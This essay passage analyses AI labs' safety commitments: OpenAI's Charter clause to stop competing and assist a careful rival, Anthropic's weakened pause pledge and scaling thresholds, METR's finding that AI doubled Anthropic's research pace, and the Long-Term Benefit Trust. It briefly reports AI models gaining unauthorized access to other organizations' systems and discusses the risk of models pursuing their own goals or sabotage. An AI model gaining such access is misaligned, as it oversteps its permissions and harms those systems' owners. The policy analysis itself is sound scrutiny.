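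OpenAI wrote that the trigger "might" be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, so it can choose another. It also didn't specify whether "success" means building AGI or building it safely. If a rival had a 70% chance of building AGI within two years, and a 50% chance that the AGI would be safe, its chance of building safe AGI would be 35%. The rival would then meet the condition only if "success" means building AGI, whether or not it is safe.

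Any forecast also depends on what counts as AGI, and OpenAI has not kept to the Charter's definition. According to techtrenches.dev, OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft tied AGI to systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit. Altman told CNBC in August 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term". In April 2026 the two companies amended their deal so that reaching AGI would no longer release OpenAI from sharing revenue with Microsoft. That removed one of the few situations in which someone with money at stake would have insisted on settling whether a system was AGI.

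OpenAI has not committed to any particular interpretation of its promise. "Stop competing" could mean that OpenAI stops training more capable models, or that it also stops selling ChatGPT. "Assisting" could mean anything from sharing safety research to handing over staff and computing power. In a moderate version, OpenAI would stop trying to build AGI itself, keep selling its existing models to pay its bills, and lend its researchers and chips to the leading project.

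The Charter leaves the decision to "we", which since 2025 has meant in practice the board of OpenAI Group. That board decides safety questions and business questions under different rules, and giving up a race to AGI is plausibly both. The California agreement does not give the Foundation's safety committee the power to order the company to help a rival. The Foundation could replace the company's directors with people who would honor the clause, but most of the company's directors also sit on the Foundation's board. So OpenAI would judge whether a competitor deserved its help, knowing that it could lose most of its business if it said yes.

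### The clause applied to late 2026

Not For Private Gain reports that Altman said in an interview he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Anthropic and Google both sell models that compete with OpenAI's best. If Altman is right, it is hard to argue that either rival is more than two years behind, and both would meet the suggested trigger. But what Altman would call AGI may fall short of the Charter's definition, which requires outperforming people at most valuable work. The June plan's forecast for March 2028, about AI's share of OpenAI's research, also set a lower bar than that definition.

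It is harder to tell whether a rival is ahead. Altman's forecast was about OpenAI, so he may think OpenAI will reach AGI first. Outsiders cannot check who is ahead, because developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, and progress toward AGI depends partly on research they keep secret.

Anthropic is the most obvious candidate for OpenAI's assistance. Zarkesh (2026), a former Anthropic employee, wrote in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that the company selects for altruistic people and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is "driven by an immense care for the world". But Zarkesh left partly because of doubts that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. Employees who believed their company was the most likely to do good also had a reason to keep it ahead, which made compromising on safety easier to justify. If Zarkesh is right, Anthropic may be value-aligned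 but not safety-conscious enough for OpenAI's promise to apply.

This is one insider's judgment, but there is other evidence on both sides. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Trump administration unrestricted use of its AI for the military, and the government labeled it a supply chain risk. OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War on 28 February (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*). Anthropic gave up government business over a principle, as a safety-conscious company should be willing to do. OpenAI could reply that the two companies disagreed about values. Anthropic's models have also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, though Not For Private Gain considered OpenAI's Hugging Face incident more serious.

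Google DeepMind has a similar mission but belongs to an ordinary for-profit company, so neither trustees nor a nonprofit can hold it to that mission. Lévesque's argument implies that this makes little practical difference, but anyone who thinks corporate structure matters would have more doubts about Google than about Anthropic.

| Condition | Anthropic | Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Even chance of AGI within two years | Met if Altman's forecast for OpenAI is right, otherwise disputed | Same |
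| Close before OpenAI | Undecidable from public evidence | Undecidable from public evidence |
| Value-aligned | Met by its stated mission, disputed by its conduct | Same, with weaker outside control |
| Safety-conscious | Disputed | Disputed |

On this evidence, nobody outside the companies can show that the clause requires OpenAI to stop competing today. But given OpenAI's own forecast, it is unreasonable to assume that the timing condition is far from being met. If OpenAI thinks the other conditions are unmet, it has not explained why.

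### When several developers are equally close

The clause assumes that one project is ahead. Suppose instead that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have an independent 60% chance of building AGI within two years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, so if the three are equally likely to be first, each has about a 31% chance of being first. Anthropic and Google would then each pass the test if it asked whether a project will probably build AGI within two years, but not if it asked whether the project will probably build it first.

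If both rivals qualify, following the clause literally would require OpenAI to help two companies that are competing with each other. If every developer had made the same promise, each might have to stop and assist the others, leaving no project to assist. OpenAI could avoid helping both rivals by choosing the more careful one. Together, the two companies might gain enough of a lead over the third to have time for testing, a lead that none of the three has now. But the third company might speed up in response, and OpenAI would be relying on its own opinion of which rival was safer.

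OpenAI published the Charter in April 2018 (Willison, 2026), before Anthropic existed. A close contest among several companies has since become normal. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggested that the boom in generative AI might not have come so quickly without the rivalry between those two companies. In *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia (2026) blamed their split for a race toward more powerful models. The rivalry makes the clause harder to apply, but OpenAI wrote the clause to prevent this kind of race.

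### Whether the clause is still in force

Altman's April 2026 essay, *Our principles*, does not contain the promise, but it did not replace the Charter, which is a separate page that OpenAI never took down. Desmarais compared the two texts accurately but treated them as versions of one document, and so wrongly reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found the page still on OpenAI's site with the clause intact, and rated OpenAI "Compliant" with its duty to publish the Charter.

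The clause had firmer support before the restructuring, when the operating agreement of OpenAI's for-profit company gave the Charter's principles precedence over "any obligation to generate a profit", as Not For Private Gain noted in 2025. In its 2023 planning essay, OpenAI described the clause as a promise to assist other organizations "instead of racing with them". It listed the clause with the profit cap and the nonprofit's control as features that aligned its incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI has since removed the cap and narrowed the nonprofit's control, leaving only the clause unchanged.

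The restructuring documents keep the clause only as part of the Charter, which California requires the company to publish and the Delaware Department of Justice requires it to use. Neither state's published terms mention the clause separately. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But Not For Private Gain pointed out that the clause is missing from the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would need to appear to be legally binding.

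If OpenAI took the Charter down, California would have a simple case that it had broken their agreement. Delaware could argue that OpenAI was not using its principles if the company left the Charter up but kept competing with a rival that met the conditions. OpenAI could answer that the conditions are worded loosely enough to leave the decision to its own judgment, and a court might well agree. Both states also identified the Charter by its web address, so the parties could dispute whether an edited page would comply.

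*Our principles* therefore did not replace the Charter as a formal commitment, but it may be replacing the Charter as a description of how OpenAI works. In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI wrote that "five core principles" guided its work and linked to Altman's essay. On the Charter page, OpenAI still presents the Charter as the principles it uses to carry out its mission. Neither the essay nor the Charter explains which prevails if they conflict.

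That omission is a poor start for the principle Altman called "Adaptability", in which he promised to be open about changes to OpenAI's principles. Publishing five new principles was itself a change, and readers had to work out for themselves what had happened to the old ones. The promise is still useful for the future. OpenAI may change any principle without advance notice, but if it quietly deleted the stop-and-assist clause, it would break Altman's promise and invite a dispute with two states.

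### The nearest wording from 2026

In *Our principles*, Altman came closest to the clause when he wrote that he expected periods of collaboration, with "other AGI efforts" among OpenAI's partners.

| | Charter, 2018 | *Our principles*, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strength | "We commit" | "We expect" |
| Trigger | A careful project is close to AGI before OpenAI | Serious problems with alignment, safety or society remain unsolved |
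| Partners | The project that is ahead | Governments, international agencies and other developers |
| What OpenAI does for them | Assists | Collaborates |
| OpenAI's own attempt at AGI | Ends, or at least stops competing | Continues once the problems are "sufficiently solved" |

The newer wording suits a close contest better because it applies no matter who is ahead and doesn't require OpenAI to choose a winner. It also covers harm to society, which a careful leader could cause even with a well-behaved AI. But OpenAI no longer promises in this passage to let someone else build AGI. It expects to wait for a while and then carry on, so the passage gives a rival no reason to think OpenAI will ever leave the race.

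### Honoring the clause or relying on shared standards

Much of the case for acting on the clause now comes from OpenAI's own leaders. Altman thinks AGI is very close, and Pachocki has warned that progress on alignment may not sufficiently outpace progress in intelligence. A company that believes both is in the situation that worried OpenAI in 2018, and it is hard to see when the clause would apply if it doesn't now. Not For Private Gain argued in 2025 that OpenAI's mission might under some circumstances require it not to compete, though it has not claimed that a rival meets the clause's conditions.

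The best reason to doubt that the clause could ever work is that several other developers would keep racing after OpenAI stopped. The field might also become less careful if OpenAI's customers moved to a company with lower standards. Investors who paid for a leading AI company would resist, and the favored rival might not want OpenAI's help.

American competition law is another obstacle. A company may normally decide on its own to stop making a product, but the Sherman Act restricts agreements between competitors not to compete, and the clause relies on "case-by-case agreements". Four consumers have already sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an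 antitrust waiver, while Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. A signed contract to stop competing would give such plaintiffs much stronger evidence than public statements do.

Shared standards avoid some of these problems because they can apply to every developer and do not require OpenAI to shut down its own research. Lehane said in September that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Strict enough standards could give a leading lab the time that OpenAI wanted to give it in 2018. But other companies or governments would have to agree to them, whereas OpenAI could stop competing by itself.

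Even modest cooperation between OpenAI and Anthropic has been difficult. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* described a plan for each company to look for faults in the other's models. The deal reached the contract stage and then collapsed, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026). Ehsan presented the failure as a trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape. One failed deal can't prove a claim that broad, but it does suggest that OpenAI could not improvise a far larger agreement in the last months before AGI.

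Preparation would therefore help whichever view is right, and OpenAI could do much of it without a rival's consent or an antitrust waiver. It could name the people who would decide, publish the evidence they would use, and state whether it thinks Anthropic or Google meets the conditions today. Not For Private Gain asked in November 2025 how OpenAI would put the clause into practice, and asked again in September 2026, because OpenAI had given little public indication of how it views the promise. Until OpenAI says more, a rival deciding whether it has time for more testing has no good reason to count on OpenAI's help.

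## Anthropic's promises not to speed up AI, and its revised pause pledge

Anthropic's early promises were about its own effect on the speed of AI, whereas OpenAI had promised to stop competing with a careful rival. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it did not want to accelerate AI progress, and later that year it pledged to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. It has since become one of the leading developers, and in February 2026 it gave up the general pledge to pause.

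### What Anthropic published in March 2023

In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic wrote that it might prefer the transition to powerful AI to take place "over centuries rather than years or decades". In the same sentence, it said it had to prepare for the outcomes it expected, and it thought AI might match people on most intellectual tasks within ten years. Anthropic was therefore stating a preference, not a plan that it could later break.

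Anthropic made two other statements that are easier to check. It said that it generally did not publish its capabilities research, meaning work on making models more capable. It also said that it had trained the first version of Claude, its main model, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. If it had released Claude that summer, Claude would have been on the market months before ChatGPT, so Anthropic probably gave up a valuable advantage.

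Anthropic also made a commitment about how to act while nobody knew how hard AI safety would be. It described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods are largely good enough. In the intermediate one, a catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, safety is essentially unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced AI. The pessimistic scenario might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems existed, so Anthropic wrote that it should assume it might be in the pessimistic one until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. If the evidence supported the pessimistic scenario, Anthropic would "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could act.

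Anthropic did not say how much evidence would be sufficient, or what the assumption would stop it from doing in the meantime. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since sounded more confident, saying in July 2025 that he saw "absolutely no evidence" that people would be unable to control the technology. The 2023 standard was stricter because it called for evidence of safety, not just a lack of evidence of danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei wrote that he believed AI could be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. That also reverses the default, because Anthropic now continues unless it becomes convinced that AI cannot be built safely.

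Amodei did call on the whole industry to slow down in September 2026, which is the closest Anthropic has come to sounding the alarm.

### Why a safety company would build leading models

*Core views* also contains the main argument against holding back. Anthropic wrote that a major reason it existed was to do safety research on frontier models, and gave four reasons why smaller ones would not do:

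- The most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers using written principles, and a weak model cannot do this well.
- Researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to prove it.

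Anthropic admitted that this created "a difficult trade-off". It had to make every effort to keep safety research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers working on systems "far behind the frontier".

This is a good argument for staying close to the best models, but a weaker one for building or selling the best model. A laboratory six months behind the leader can study most of what the leader has built. It is hard to stay exactly that close, because rivals keep their newest models secret and a company has to choose its training runs long before it knows what they will release. Large models also cost so much that Anthropic needed customers and investors, who prefer the best product. But these are business reasons for leading, and *Core views* argues for frontier models on scientific grounds.

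Anthropic also said in 2023 that using AI in AI research could make the transition "especially swift". It saw early signs of this in models that helped researchers write code.

### What others recall being told

Several people outside the company came away from conversations with Amodei believing that Anthropic had made a stronger promise. The most detailed account is by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, who recalled discussing the subject with Amodei in late October 2022. As Branwen understood it, Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only second-best ones, waiting for someone else to go first. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, reportedly believed that the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier. Nishad Singh, another early investor, had the same impression, according to a second-hand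 account.

Some Anthropic employees later replied, also according to second-hand accounts, that this had been roughly the company's strategy for a time but never an explicit commitment.

Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and, by its own account, advanced the frontier. Many of its later models have done the same. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei wrote about giving up parts of "our commercial lead".

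| Statement | Where it comes from | Consistent with releasing a leading model? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic generally does not publish capabilities research | *Core views* | Yes |
| Anthropic held back the first Claude in 2022 | *Core views*, describing a past decision | Yes |
| Anthropic must make every effort not to accelerate the deployment of dangerous technology | *Core views* | Depends on whether the model is dangerous |
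| Anthropic will release only models that are no better than those already available | Recollections of private conversations | No |

Releasing Claude 3 Opus therefore did not clearly break any published promise, but it did break the private one if Amodei made it. Anthropic's earlier releases do not show whether he did. Claude 1 and Claude 2 were weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4, as the supposed policy required, but that could also be because Anthropic was behind.

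Branwen and Moskovitz probably did not both imagine the policy, since their recollections are so similar. Most likely, Amodei described what the company intended at the time and his listeners took it as a promise. Even if so, people who invested in the company or supported it partly because of this strategy had reason to expect an announcement when it changed. Critics say that Anthropic never clearly acknowledged the change. A private assurance like this is nearly useless to the public, which cannot learn its exact terms or find out when it has lapsed.

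### The 2023 pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) published a much more precise commitment, the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy adapted biosafety levels, which require laboratories to take stricter precautions with more dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) combined a set of dangerous abilities with the precautions they required. Anthropic placed its existing models at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, such as an attack with a biological weapon, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own.

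Anthropic promised to pause training, delay release, or both, whenever it could build more capable models but could not yet follow the safety procedures for their AI Safety Level (ASL). It had to have security against theft in place before training an ASL-3 model, and protection against misuse before deploying one, even internally.

The policy had a safety margin. Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in method, grew fourfold. It aimed to set the tests to trigger when a model was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute away from becoming dangerous, so a model that narrowly missed triggering one test should trigger the next before becoming dangerous. If a test triggered before the safeguards for the next level were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It could resume if it found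 that the test had been too cautious. Otherwise it had to wait until it had defined the next level and put the required security in place.

Other clauses made the pledge more credible. Anthropic undertook to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It also wrote in a footnote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' language models would not make the same risk acceptable in its own, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". The main exception was that Anthropic could loosen its restrictions substantially, after consulting governments, in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe.

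Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming a British government proposal, called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of a policy the company was adopting unilaterally.

Anthropic loosened parts of the policy before 2026. In the second version, from October 2024, it extended the maximum time between routine tests from three months to six. It also reported small lapses in the policy's first year, including a set of tests finished three days late. The second version also widened the emergency exception, which could then apply to an ordinary competitor as well as a rogue state. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

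Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version that took effect in May 2025, still opens with the pledge, describing itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels". That month, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for the first time. It met its own security standard, but it had made that standard easier to meet by excluding theft by sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had excluded only insiders working for a foreign state.

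### What changed in February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are more demanding, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| | September 2023 | May 2025 | February 2026 |
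| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | Do not train or deploy | Publish an assessment of the risk; delay only in two situations |
| If a rival's models are as dangerous | Irrelevant, outside an extreme emergency | May lower safeguards | May count in favor of going ahead, with extra disclosure and approval |
| Stronger safeguards for future models | Required | Required | Mostly recommended to the industry |

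Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. It replaced the old pledge with a promise to publish two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals that are explicitly not "hard commitments". A Risk Report, due every three to six months, explains how dangerous the company's models are and why it believes the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals posing similar risks, its board and the trustees who elect part of the board must approve the report.

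Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. In practice, this means a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

| Anthropic's situation | What it promises |
| --- | --- |
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
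| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind | Delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| At least one competitor has such a model or is close to one, and its safeguards are weak or unknown | No promise to delay |

The last row describes an ordinary race, the situation in which the 2023 pledge would have mattered most. Even the promise to delay when ahead can lapse before Anthropic finishes its safety case. If it had an eight-month lead and needed a year to make the case, it could resume after about eight months. A third promise, to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards when they cost no more, need not involve any delay.

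OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause applies when a careful rival is ahead, and Anthropic's clearest remaining promise applies when Anthropic itself is ahead. Neither commitment covers a situation in which two developers are level with a careless third developer.

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally, made delay conditional, and turned most of the stronger safeguards it had planned into advice for the industry. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. Any company has that freedom, so the clarification gave outsiders nothing new to rely on.

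### Anthropic's reasons and the objections to them

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem: all developers would be better off if they all held back, but any developer that held back alone would lose out. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told Time magazine, as Semafor reported, that it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

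Anthropic (2026) added three reasons based on its experience with the old policy. First, tests had not produced clear answers. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not call the risk low, but these results were not enough to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Second, the federal government had not acted on safety as Anthropic had hoped. Third, some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND that described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

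These are serious problems, but Anthropic knew about some of them in 2023. It already had competitors then, and it specifically refused to treat their behavior as an excuse. In the new policy, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals continued. It gave up the pledge because it expected the pledge to become harder to keep, before it had tried to keep it under those conditions.

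The timing strengthens the critics' case. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a formal argument that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached this threshold. Two weeks later, it replaced the threshold with a higher one. In Anthropic's defense, it had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for each major new model. Those reports covered much of what the formal argument would have, and the new Risk Reports continue the practice.

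Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments deserved any trust. Anthropic has a partial defense, since the second version of the policy already allowed it to lower its safeguards because of a rival. But Anthropic put that exception in a footnote and the commitment in the opening sentence. Williams and Freund observed that Anthropic gave the impression that the pledge was binding and did not correct people who believed this.

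Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but came to view it more favorably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If they were right, the old pledge would have failed when needed, and it also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Under the new policy, Anthropic can admit a danger without having to stop, so it might report more frankly. They worried, though, that other companies would weaken their own policies without becoming more open in return. They also thought that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation.

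A pledge can be useful even if the company would probably break it. Breaking it in public would have embarrassed Anthropic and might have brought in regulators, and keeping it would have been a strong signal that the danger was real. A Risk Report that describes an unacceptable risk, accompanied by a decision to continue anyway, is less likely to have either effect. Risk Reports also depend on Anthropic's own account of its models. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the first Risk Report's section on automated research and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic relied on a staff survey that was too small and too loosely worded to provide much evidence about the risk.

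### Amodei's "race to the top"

Amodei defends building leading models with a theory he calls the "Race to the Top". In his November essay, he described it as showing that responsible practices are possible and then using competition to spread them, and denied that it means building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. He gave hiring as an example. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He wrote that after a few candidates have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

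The Responsible Scaling Policy is the best evidence for this theory. Anthropic was the first to publish such a framework, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months, according to Anthropic. Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies with such frameworks by 2026, and wrote that the frameworks had become a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Other pressures, including governments' own demands, may also have contributed to their spread.

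Amodei acknowledged "a real tension" in the theory. A leading company can do more to pull the others upward, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He wrote that Anthropic had made many mistakes in handling this tension, and that it had often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He thought the record supported the strategy overall.

Anthropic said in 2023 that it did not want to advance the rate of AI progress, but Amodei now accepts some acceleration as a consequence of having influence. The strategy is therefore justified only if the improvement in other companies' safety outweighs the lost time. He gave no estimate of either, and one would be hard to make because nobody can observe how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved if Anthropic had stayed behind them.

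The history of the scaling policy also weakens the claim that a company must lead to have influence. When Anthropic published the policy in 2023 and others began to copy it, Anthropic's best model was Claude 2, which was weaker than GPT-4. Amodei allowed in a footnote that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that is not leading. The scaling policy, Anthropic's most successful example, suggests that it can work quite well. But other companies may also copy Anthropic when it withdraws a promise, as Williams and Freund feared after February.

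Amodei still thinks halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he thinks the world must now slow AI development enough to steer it, and has proposed a three-step plan to do this with other companies and governments.

### How fast Anthropic has been moving

On 12 September, Amodei urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, were then at Anthropic measuring how fast it was developing AI. From 12 August to 29 October, they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

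METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024, when it released Claude 3 Opus, and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR used an index that combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), equivalent to about two years of progress in one.

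The estimate is less certain than that interval suggests. It ranged from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9, depending on how METR analyzed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR thought that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to tests than other companies'. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how far the result applies to more complex work.

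METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current speedup, although other causes were probably important in late 2025. It also found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

To double the overall pace of progress, researchers must work much more than twice as fast, as Cotra (2026) explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) AI improves through better methods and more computing power. If each normally supplies half of the progress, doubling the total without adding computing power any faster requires researchers to improve their methods three times as fast. They also need computing power for experiments, so extra labor alone has a limited effect. In Cotra's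 simple model, the required labor is the square of the speedup, so tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times the labor. Allowing for uncertainty, and for discoveries getting harder to make, Cotra guessed that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Staff informally reported about 12 times. That agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence, since METR's earlier research found that people judge such effects poorly.

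The public cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It gave the same reason in 2023 for not publishing capabilities research, so it appears to have kept that promise. Withholding this information also protects a commercial advantage and now keeps outsiders from judging how fast the company is going.

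Anthropic has kept its promise about publication but moved away from the purpose behind it. In 2023 it held back from publishing to avoid speeding up AI progress. By 2026 it was deliberately advancing its own progress about twice as fast as before. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic made recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan in its October stock-market filing and warned that it would lose to its rivals without it.

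### The threshold Anthropic has met

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. As Cotra describes the version in force since July 2026, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

The threshold is higher than it may sound. The February wording, about compressing two years of progress into one, left readers unsure whether Anthropic meant the progress of AI itself or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic settled on the progress of AI and said that this did not significantly change the policy. But if Cotra's estimate is roughly right, researchers' productivity would double long before the pace of AI progress did, so a threshold based on productivity would have given a much earlier warning.

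Anthropic's statements about the threshold changed quickly:

| 2026 | Statement |
| --- | --- |
| August | The public Risk Report put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Early November | An amended stock-market filing warned that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it, but called this "uncertain" |
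| 10 November | A further amendment announced that Anthropic had met it |

The version of the August report that METR read was less definite than the public one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also wrote that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. This counts against the hope that Anthropic would report more frankly once crossing a threshold no longer risked a pause.

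Anthropic was answering different questions in the last two statements in the table, although they look contradictory. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, pointed out that the statement of 9 November was about one model, while the filing of 10 November was about the direction of the company's research. As a cautious company should, Anthropic declared the threshold met based on "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. It did so five days after METR published its estimate and eight days before Anthropic set the price of its shares.

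Under the February text, the consequences of reaching this threshold include ambitious security research, closer monitoring of the company's own AI development, systematic checks of Claude's behavior, and reports on all of these with outside review. None of them requires a delay. The promise to delay when ahead would apply only if Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a similar model, which is hard to imagine while OpenAI is directing its own research toward recursive self-improvement. The promise to match careful competitors would apply only if all of them could make a strong case that they had contained the risk, but OpenAI's chief scientist has publicly doubted that alignment is progressing fast enough.

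Before February, Anthropic set the higher of its two thresholds for automated research at nearly the same acceleration. Reaching that threshold would have required stronger safeguards. Without them, Anthropic would have had to stop or openly invoke its exception for when rivals were careless.

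## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic writes its own safety policy and decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is its main attempt to hold the people who make these decisions accountable to someone besides investors. The trust elects directors, so its power depends on how many it can elect and who can change that number.

### The design of September 2023

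In most companies, stockholders elect the directors, can remove or sue them, and often pay them in shares. Anthropic argued that this works badly when a company could greatly harm or help people who never deal with it. Bystanders hurt by a security disaster, for example, have no contract they can cancel, as a dissatisfied Claude customer does. Anthropic therefore created "a different kind of stockholder", the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

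That stockholder is a trust with five trustees. It owns a special class of stock, Class T, which it uses to elect and remove directors. It is a purpose trust, set up to pursue an aim rather than to benefit named people. Its aim is the same as Anthropic's, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The trustees must see that Anthropic balances this aim against stockholders' financial interests, so they cannot pursue safety at any cost to investors.

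The trustees get no shares in Anthropic, though they reportedly earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect future trustees without a vote by the board or the public.

The trust's power was to grow in stages. Its outside lawyers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that it would elect one of five directors, then two, then three. The timing depended on the date and on how much money Anthropic had raised, but the trust was to elect a majority within four years. Anthropic thought that a young company often runs best with few overseers, and it wanted time to correct mistakes in an experimental design.

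Anthropic expected the trust to intervene rarely, for example to make sure that the company's leaders check future models for catastrophic risks instead of putting first place in the market above everything else. It did not expect the trust to intervene in everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. Anthropic must also notify the trust before it takes certain major steps. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), these include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Notice does not let the trustees block a step, but it gives them time to act through the directors they chose.

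### Seats, vacancies and expertise

By 2026 the trust could elect four of the board's seven directors. On 14 April it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, which gave its appointees a majority of the seats. The other three were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Jay Kreps, a technology executive.

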